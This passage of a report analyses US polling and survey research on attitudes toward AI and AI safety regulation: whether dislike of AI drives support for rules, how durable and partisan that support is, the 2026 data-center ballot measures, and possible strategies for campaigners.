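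Small effects are also hard to detect. Judging by its margin of error, the energy experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more in people's views about their own work. Since the negative text moved views on the environment by 29 points, the experiment would often have missed a spillover ratio below about 0.28, even with more than 2,000 participants.

Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. This was easy in the energy experiment, where the researchers kept only people who could name AI and one other plausible topic as its subject. Guessing could bias the results in either direction. Participants who think the researchers want criticism of AI might lower every rating, which would look like spillover. If they think the study is about the environment, they might lower only that rating, which would hide any real spillover.

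Researchers could avoid much of this by asking the follow-up questions weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey. That survey could ask about AI issues that the original text didn't mention, and about a technology other than AI to identify people who had become more pessimistic in general.

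## Does disliking AI mean supporting rules on it?

People who see AI as dangerous are more likely to support restrictions on it, but most people who like AI want rules too. Broad safety rules are now so popular that dislike of AI can explain only a small part of the support for them. Dislike could explain more of the support for stronger measures, such as halting development.

### Using AI and governing it

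If opinion on AI came from one general feeling, people who disliked AI should both oppose its use and want to restrict it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, studied what shapes each view. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 "experts", mostly technology workers who had just finished a graduate course on AI.

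Participants said how much they thought AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be "used", "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They answered first for AI in general and then for six applications: predictive policing, automation of work, medical diagnosis, driverless cars, personalized news and recommendations, and autonomous weapons.

The researchers fitted a structural equation model to the public's answers. It assumes that people's backgrounds and values affect how much benefit they expect from AI, and that backgrounds, values and expected benefit all affect support for using and governing it. The model included four values:

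- Individualism is the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism is a wish for more equality between groups, such as those defined by race, gender or wealth.
- Risk aversion is a tendency to avoid risks in life generally.
- Techno-skepticism is unease about new technology of any kind, such as a belief that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable".

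People who expected more benefit from AI were much more supportive of using it, but expected benefit was only weakly related to whether they wanted it governed. The table shows how much of the variation in support for governance the model explained, both in full and with each set of links removed.

| Model | "Carefully managed" | "Regulated by the government" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 23.5% | 20.1% |
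| Without links from expected benefit to support | 22.0% | 19.0% |
| Without links from the four values | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Leaving out expected benefit barely changed how much the model could explain, while leaving out the values cut it by more than half. The same comparison doesn't work for support for using AI because the model's estimate of explained variation was unreliable, so the finding about use rests on the estimated strength of each link.

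Techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI. Individualists were more supportive, and so were egalitarians and risk-averse people, although egalitarianism and risk aversion usually go with suspicion of new technology. Support for governance depended more on individualism and political orientation, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues see as signs of a person's attitude to regulation in general. This fits the shared-cause account, since someone who wants a small government has a reason to oppose AI regulation whatever they think of AI.

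Some groups showed the opposite of what a general feeling would predict. Older people were more hesitant about using AI but also less supportive of government regulation. People with higher incomes, people in analytical jobs and city residents were more supportive of both using AI and regulating it. On a five-point scale, the experts were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public, but the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points.

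The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, when few people had strong opinions on AI. The direction of each link is also an assumption, and a model with some links reversed could fit the same answers equally well.

A larger gap is that the model included expected benefit from AI but not perceived danger. Hope and fear are partly separate, so fear could increase support for rules even if a lack of hope had no effect. Later studies measured something closer to fear.

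### Fear and trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 AIMS supplement to test what predicts support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI. The ban score combined support for a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on sentient AI. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor, holding the other predictors and demographics constant.

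| Predictor | Slowing development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | -0.18 | -0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | -0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support, and the full model explained 46% of the variation in support for each policy. But the risk score averaged answers to four broad statements about human extinction and harm to oneself, people in the United States and future generations. It therefore can't show whether people feared a particular danger or AI in general.

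Some experimental evidence suggests that a particular worry can affect support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing jobs increased that support, but only among people who knew more about technology.

The result for trust in government is easy to misread. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favor regulation, but that holds only when comparing people who trust AI and AI companies equally. In reality, people who trust government more also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI itself (0.39), and both of those go with less support for a slowdown. Before the analysis took perceived risk into account, the three links were 0.23 for government, -0.27 for companies and -0.37 for AI. The overall correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown is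 therefore about:

0.23 - (0.27 × 0.50) - (0.37 × 0.39) = -0.05

Knowing only that someone trusts government to regulate AI barely helps predict whether they want to slow it down. A pollster who asked only about trust could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found no clear link between trust in government and support for regulation, even after adjusting for other characteristics. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", a much milder proposal than a slowdown or a ban. Their answers had no clear link with left-right ideology either.

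The survey also asked whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, which is close to a measure of overall attitude. People who saw a risk were 0.63 points more supportive of regulation than people who saw an opportunity, as the general-feeling account predicts. But people in the middle were the least supportive, 0.21 points below those who saw an opportunity. If dislike alone made people support rules, the middle group would have fallen between the other two. Some people in the middle may have had no firm view on either question and chosen the midpoint for both.

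*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed a 2023 German survey using Bayesian networks, which map how answers to different questions depend on one another. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought current policy was adequate, and on their political alignment. Someone could fear AI a great deal and still see no need for new rules if they thought the existing ones were good enough.

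### Rules that nearly everyone supports

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults whether AI companies should have to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development". Most (86%) supported this, and 9% opposed it. In a separate question, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI.

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults in the same week. Eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, and as many said the same about protecting US workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These are aims rather than rules, so a person could endorse both and still oppose every bill meant to achieve them.

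Support this broad has to include many people who aren't especially negative about AI. In Pew's June poll, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. Even if all of them were among the 86% who support safety standards, at least 34% of adults would support standards without being more concerned than excited.

The 34% above is only illustrative, because it combines figures from different polls. Quinnipiac's September poll avoids this problem. In that poll, 86% of adults supported safety standards, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. At least 33% of adults therefore supported standards without expecting more harm than good. At least 20% supported standards and expected more good than harm (86% + 34% - 100%), which is about six in ten of those who expected more good.

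Near-universal support for a rule also limits how strongly that support can correlate with dislike of AI. If every pessimist in the Quinnipiac poll supported safety standards, about 70% of the other respondents would also have to support them to match the overall level of support. The correlation between pessimism and support would then be 0.43, the highest possible. The next table repeats this calculation for other questions in the poll.

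| View | Share who hold it | Smallest share who hold it without expecting more harm than good | Highest possible correlation with expecting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails are important | 91% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Companies should meet independent safety standards | 86% | 33% | 0.43 |
| Companies should stop or slow development | 77% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | 0% | 0.62 |

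A correlation of 0.43 means that expecting harm could account for at most 18% of the variation in who supports safety standards. These limits apply only to yes-or-no answers. Pessimists might support standards much more strongly than optimists do, and a poll that counts only supporters and opponents would not show that.

The gap in support for regulation can be small. In an October poll, reported in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, as did 57% of those who said they loved it. Frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be more anxious than hopeful about AI (26% compared with 40%), but almost as likely to want more regulation (62% compared with 66%).

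People who like AI may want rules because they expect to keep using it, much as frequent flyers have reason to want planes inspected, but the poll's respondents weren't asked why.

### When rules get specific or costly

More drastic measures get less support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of adults wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, at least 23% of adults held that view but did not choose the option to stop development.

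Support for AI rules was somewhat lower when they gave the government stronger powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 US adults in which 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

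When people have to choose, they also seem to prefer standards to the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that US voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever they were an option. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the options itself, but a forced choice at least prevents people from agreeing to everything.

When people don't have to choose between moderate and extreme measures, many seem willing to accept both. In the AIMS supplement, average support was 4.79 out of 7 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for banning advanced AI. The conflicting results on banning conscious AI suggest that answers about bans may also depend heavily on wording.

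Expecting a harm doesn't mean supporting every remedy for it, either. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Nearly half (48%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community. But only 24% thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be a beneficial response, and 58% disagreed. Retraining workers, which fits more easily with most political views, had 76% support. The officials' party also affected their policy preferences more than it affected what they expected AI to do.

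People also disagree about who should regulate AI. A Fox News poll reported in December 2025 found little agreement on this, although eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI (Balara, 2025). Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Of those asked, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

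Many people evidently support rules on AI without trusting the government to write good ones. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported another poll, in which 63% of voters did not trust the federal government to regulate AI properly. If the same were true of all adults, at least 49% would support mandatory safety standards despite that distrust (86% + 63% - 100%).

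Two of the main proposals in AI policy are liability, which would make companies pay for damage their systems cause, and licensing, which would require them to get permission before building or releasing powerful AI. No published study seems to have tested whether support for either depends on overall attitude to AI, trust in government or particular worries. Liability would be especially useful to test, because it might appeal to people who distrust both companies and regulators.

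### Considered views or easy agreement?

Few people would say they were against safety, so the word "safety" could account for some of the 86% support for safety standards. The simplest test would be to ask a random half of a sample about "independent safety standards" and the other half about "independent technical standards". No published experiment appears to have done this, but other comparisons suggest how much wording matters.

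In the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, support was considerably higher for AI being "carefully managed" than for it being "regulated by the government". The first phrase names no regulator and suggests no obvious burden, so some people who agree that AI needs managing don't have a government rule in mind.

The AIMS supplement asked people both whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development and whether they opposed it, which allows a rough estimate of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements. On a scale from 1 to 7, consistent answers should add up to 8. Average support was 4.90 and average opposition was 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so acquiescence seems to have raised each by about 0.15. Without it, average support would be 4.75, still clearly above the neutral point of 4. Acquiescence would then explain about a sixth of the public's lean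 toward regulation, though its effect could be stronger for a proposal that mentions safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey included an experiment that made it harder to simply agree with regulation. Participants first read about the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, then chose between two regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

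People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time compared with 44%. That understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time:

(56% - 0.43 × 50%) / 0.57 = 61%

This is a clear preference but far from a consensus. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 81% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll put safety before innovation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiment covered seven countries and people could also choose a proposal for its other features. But the gap suggests that asking directly about safety may make the public look more united than it is.

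When participants rated each proposal separately, even proposals with less popular features, such as rules written by technology firms, averaged above the neutral point. Many people seem willing to approve of almost any regulation when they don't have to compare it with an alternative.

Mentioning a downside doesn't necessarily reduce support, however. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll for an advocacy group in which 76% said companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. The question mentioned no downside, yet support was lower than the 86% in the Quinnipiac poll, which mentioned slower development. The comparison can't show the effect of mentioning a downside, because the Demand Progress poll took place a year earlier and offered "unsure" as an answer. But slower development may not seem like much of a downside to the many Americans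 who already think AI is moving too fast.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were 0.26 points more supportive of regulation than those who didn't. This also counts against the idea that most support comes from people agreeing with a question they hadn't thought about, because in that case people who knew more should have been less supportive.

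The best evidence that people support AI rules even after weighing an objection comes from a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 US adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Participants were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities still favored all five of the survey's proposals for domestic AI regulation, which Congress was considering at the time. The survey had no comparison group, so it could not measure how many people the argument persuaded.

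## Would public support for AI safety policy last?

Support for broad AI safety rules has changed little since 2024, and most of it remains when pollsters mention a drawback. There is much less evidence that this support affects how people vote. Opposition to data centers clearly affects votes, but blocking a data center doesn't by itself make AI safer.

Support for a policy is durable if it persists over time, holds up against drawbacks and counterarguments, and leads people to vote or act. It can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, most of the public might still favor safety testing after ten years, without anyone choosing a candidate because of it.

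### Has opinion stayed the same?

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that measures how Americans feel about AI more often than any other. Since April 2024, 11 US adults a day, recruited through Prolific, have rated how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. On a scale from -3 to 3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

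Jones estimates that support rose by 0.41 points a year until about April 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year. The date of the turning point is uncertain by several weeks, but each 30-day average includes about 330 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall fall. The general feeling about AI can evidently change direction quickly.

Support for safety rules has been steadier. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares its summer 2025 survey with one from March 2024.

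| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that makes important decisions about people must pass a government test before use | 81% | 79% |
| The government may audit such AI once it is in use | 77% | 78% |
| Companies must disclose how they trained it if the government asks | 72% | 74% |
| Ban deepfakes in political advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Require labels on public deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
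| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Only the treaty lost much support. But this is a weak test of whether support for rules depends on the general feeling, because that feeling was at about the same level at both dates. By Jones's trend lines, it rose until April 2025 and then fell by about as much.

A better test covers a period when feelings changed a lot. Between February 2025 and the end of May 2026, support for AI development fell by about one point on Jones's scale. Over nearly the same period, the share of Americans who preferred mandatory safety standards to other approaches hardly changed. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported 73% in a February 2025 poll, and the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found 78%. The questions differed somewhat, and only the earlier one mentioned approval by a government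 board. Still, the large drop in support for AI development seems to have added few supporters of mandatory standards.

The greater risk for safety campaigners is that people come to like AI more. Republicans' growing confidence in AI offers a partial test of whether that would weaken support for regulation. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers announcement, reports on surveys of about 5,000 US adults each in late 2024 and summer 2026. The share of Republicans confident that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56%, while among Democrats it fell from 56% to 44%. In 2026, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation. The announcement gives no earlier party figures on regulation, so Republican support may have been higher before their confidence grew.

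These surveys also show that a steady total can hide change. Overall confidence in AI stayed close to 46%, even though the more confident party had become the less confident one. Support for a safety rule could likewise stay at 80% while many people switched between supporting and opposing it. Detecting those switches would require a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly over several years.

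Wider use of AI doesn't seem to be making people less negative about it. Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried (48%) as everyone else.

It is less clear whether younger people will sustain negative feelings about AI. Jones found that support for AI development fell faster among younger adults. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older.

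Events could matter more than any of these trends. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where opinion on regulation has responded strongly to perceived risks and prominent events. A serious AI accident could raise support for safety rules within days, and a long period without one could weaken it.

### What happens when a policy has a cost?

In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, most people still supported domestic AI rules after hearing arguments against them. Experts from both sides checked that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available. Between 59% and 69% of participants found each argument against regulating AI decisions convincing, while between 77% and 84% found each argument for regulation convincing. For any pair of opposing arguments, at least 36% must have found both convincing (77% + 59% - 100%). This means many supporters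 saw merit in the other side's arguments.

Most people also seem willing to accept slower progress. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that 62% of voters in March 2025 wanted strict rules for safe and fair AI "even if it slows innovation". Only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation, even at greater risk.

Competition with China is a harder test, since opponents of regulation often raise it. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the same firm. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. More Republicans favored such rules than opposed them, though the margin was smaller than among Democrats.

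Support drops when a policy would give other countries power over American AI. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people by the nonprofit Fathom in early 2026. Support for international cooperation fell by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%, when it required the United States to cede control.

The China and Fathom results are compatible because the United States may lose its lead under strict domestic rules but would still make its own decisions, which it would not do under international control. Americans are also divided over cooperation. Balara reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 51% of voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act alone. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. A safety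 policy that depends on a treaty therefore has less secure public support than a domestic testing requirement.

In *AI Governance*, Fathom also found disagreement about how to achieve a popular aim. Nine in ten people said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them, but the public was split between verification before launch and faster release with continued monitoring.

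These surveys probably understate how much tradeoffs reduce support. Participants give up nothing by saying yes to a rule "even if it slows innovation", and nobody knows how much slower innovation would be. Fathom's participants had also already rated the same principles with no downsides mentioned, so some may have wanted to seem consistent. A more realistic experiment would randomly vary a specific tradeoff, such as paying $5 more a month for a chatbot or waiting two more years for a new drug.

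Public support may also face more resistance from influential people. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others. A balanced survey gives each side equal space, but these people have more means to spread their arguments in a real campaign.

### Are the parties moving apart?

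Democrats now seem more worried about AI than Republicans are. In the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, progressives and conservatives were about equally concerned overall. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

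YouGov's figures include only people who chose a strong answer, while Clearer Thinking averaged every answer, but that difference alone can't explain the contrast in their results. If opinions in each party follow a bell curve with the same spread, YouGov's 53% and 29% imply that the party averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, that is a correlation of about 0.3 between party and concern, and Clearer Thinking could detect correlations half that size.

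The whole gap may not have opened within a year, because the surveys differ in other ways. Clearer Thinking asked about specific harms, whereas YouGov's figures are for AI risks in general, which may remind people of a political argument. A conservative could fear AI scams as much as a progressive does and still be reluctant to call AI risks very serious. Clearer Thinking also measured ideology rather than party and recruited participants through a different online platform.

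Two polls that asked similar questions about the pace of AI give some sign of a growing partisan gap. Earlier in 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. By the fall, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Different organizations ran the polls, so differences in method may explain part of the change.

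The parties disagree much more about some dangers of AI than about safety rules. In the next table, the figures on views of AI come from the YouGov and ABC News polls of fall 2026, and those on rules come from Rutgers, the AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
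| AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| AI that makes important decisions should pass a government test | 81% | 84% | -3 |

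However, the policy polls are older, and the September 2026 gap in concern may not have spread to opinions on policy yet. Agreement on rules could also weaken if politicians start fighting over them.

Which party holds power may already affect how people see AI. In Jones's survey, Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency. Views of AI companies were about the same in both parties in 2024 but far apart two years later, according to The Washington Times (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If these views depend on who governs, they could reverse again under a Democratic president.

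A randomized experiment could show more directly how public support changes when a party adopts an AI safety policy. Researchers would describe the same bill to everyone but randomly vary which party they named as its sponsor. No published study appears to have done this. Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it, but it had no randomly assigned comparison group that answered without hearing Trump's name. The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) varied which party had used AI deceptively, not which party sponsored a policy.

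For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois from 2019 to 2022. They found that early AI laws often had support from both parties, partly because neither party had a fixed position. Partisan division became more likely when lawmakers treated AI as part of an issue the parties already fought over, when a bill called for stronger regulation, or when groups associated with one party led the campaign for it. A safety test that both parties accept could therefore become divisive if its backers present it mainly as a remedy for inequality.

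### Would anyone vote on it?

The main weakness of public support for AI safety policy is probably that AI matters little to people when they vote or act (low salience). In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

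AI has received far more attention since then, but the economy still seems to matter more to voters. CBS News (2026) reported, based on its exit polls, that economic issues hurt Trump's party in the November midterms. Voters who care about AI safety may also not know whom to vote for, since few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues' message test is the most direct evidence on which AI harms might lead people to act. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 US adults to learn which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant completed 15 rounds, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

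Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, behind those about inequality and mental health, and ranked last or second to last in most age groups. The researchers, who want to mobilize the public, conclude that campaigns should focus on concrete harms.

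The test ranks messages but doesn't show whether any of them would make people act. If every message were half as persuasive, participants would still choose the same ones as best and worst. Nobody signed a petition or contacted anyone during the test. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

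Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could change its rank. The mental health average was low mainly because of a single line about an AI therapist. Messages about existential risk may do better now, since leaders of AI companies have publicly called for a slowdown. But in the October 2026 ABC News poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 65% who saw a high risk of many job losses.

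Surveys of how people would vote suggest that AI could affect some elections. Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI harms. The institute campaigns on family issues, though, and asking about a single issue makes it seem more important than it would be in a real election.

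### Data centers on the ballot

Views about AI can lead to votes when there is something concrete to vote on, such as data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026. Voters sided with limiting development in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones.

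In the national ABC News poll, about two-thirds of Americans also opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports similar opposition among midterm voters. But the 41 places weren't typical of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where residents have already organized.

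Much of the opposition is about specific harms. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) links the results to concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. This fits the earlier finding that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in a few months while Americans' overall view of AI barely changed. In Jones's survey, too, the odds that people mentioned water or electricity when explaining their view of AI rose about 6.5-fold each year.

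The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that wider concerns about AI also matter. 57% of voters chose to ban a local data center when the alternative was to allow it under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safeguards. So at least a third of those who had chosen a ban changed their answer. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers, but not electricity bills, water or land, so someone who cared only about their electricity bill would have had no reason to switch.

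This is good news for safety campaigners because it suggests some opponents of data centers would accept regulation. However, a large minority (38%) still wanted a ban. Some of them may be worried about local costs that the safeguards did not address, and others may object to AI itself.

### Building a coalition on general dislike

AI safety campaigners could try to unite everyone who dislikes AI. Suppose they want a law requiring companies to test whether powerful models could help someone build a biological weapon. They could present the law as a way to rein in an industry that threatens jobs, takes artists' work and drives up electricity bills.

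The best argument for this strategy is that the coalition could be large and could include people who disagree about almost everything else. In the ABC News poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, far more than have a strong view on testing for biological weapons. Warnings about existential risk did worst in the message test, so campaigners may need to raise other grievances to get attention.

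The main weakness of public support is that people who dislike AI may want policies that do little for safety. A town that bans a data center may lower its own electricity demand, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. Even people with the same fear can want different remedies. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Those who saw AI as an economic threat favored policies to delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems. Neither policy would necessarily show whether a model could help build a weapon.

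Support could also collapse if people came to like AI, but the risk depends on the policy. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Suppose this share fell by 17 points, about as much as negative views of AI have risen over three years in the YouGov polling that Axios cites. Suppose also, most pessimistically, that support depends on expecting harm as much as the totals allow, and that people who change their minds about AI adopt the policy views of those who never expected harm.

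| Policy | Support in September 2026 | Support if 17 points fewer expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 81% |
| Stopping development until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 20% |

Without general dislike of AI, safety standards would keep most of their support, while the call for a halt would lose a third. The most popular policies therefore depend least on general dislike, which is riskiest as a basis for drastic policies.

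A coalition built on dislike of AI may also struggle to compromise. Some members would oppose AI even if it were safe and beneficial, and for them a testing law could be worse than no law because it would make AI more acceptable. The AI Policy Institute found that 66% of voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems, while 21% preferred the ban. Campaigners could lose that 21% and still have majority support, but the loss would hurt the campaign if it relied on them for volunteers and donations.

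### Tying each policy to a specific harm

The other strategy is to defend each policy by pointing to the harm it would prevent. To defend a safety test, for example, campaigners would explain how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, what the test involves and what happens if a model fails.

The best case for this approach is that people would have a lasting reason to support the policy. Someone who wants the test because of biological weapons can enjoy using a chatbot and still want the test. Supporters also know what the law should achieve, which makes it easier to tell a useful law from a symbolic one. People who like AI can support the policy too, which matters because half of the Americans in the ABC News poll said AI was good for them personally.

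The main weakness is that the harms that matter most for AI safety may not move people to act. Messages about jobs and children did best in the message test, but a law on children's chatbots wouldn't require testing models for dangerous capabilities. Learning about one AI harm also seems to have limited effects on people's other views, so a campaign about jobs may win support for policies on jobs but little support for other AI policies.

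Support tied to a harm can also disappear if the harm ends or people stop believing in it. If companies cut data centers' water use, people who opposed them only because of water should stop. That would be reasonable, but it is a problem for campaigners who hoped to keep their support for another cause. Support based on a danger that hasn't happened yet is especially vulnerable, because each year without it can look like evidence that the warnings were wrong.

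The divide between the parties also depends on the harm. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 30 points for inequality and 16 for extinction, but majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Overall, 73% of Americans did, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Companies can also test for this danger before they release a model. Campaigners for mandatory testing could therefore use hacking to make their case to both parties, without first persuading anyone that AI might end humanity.
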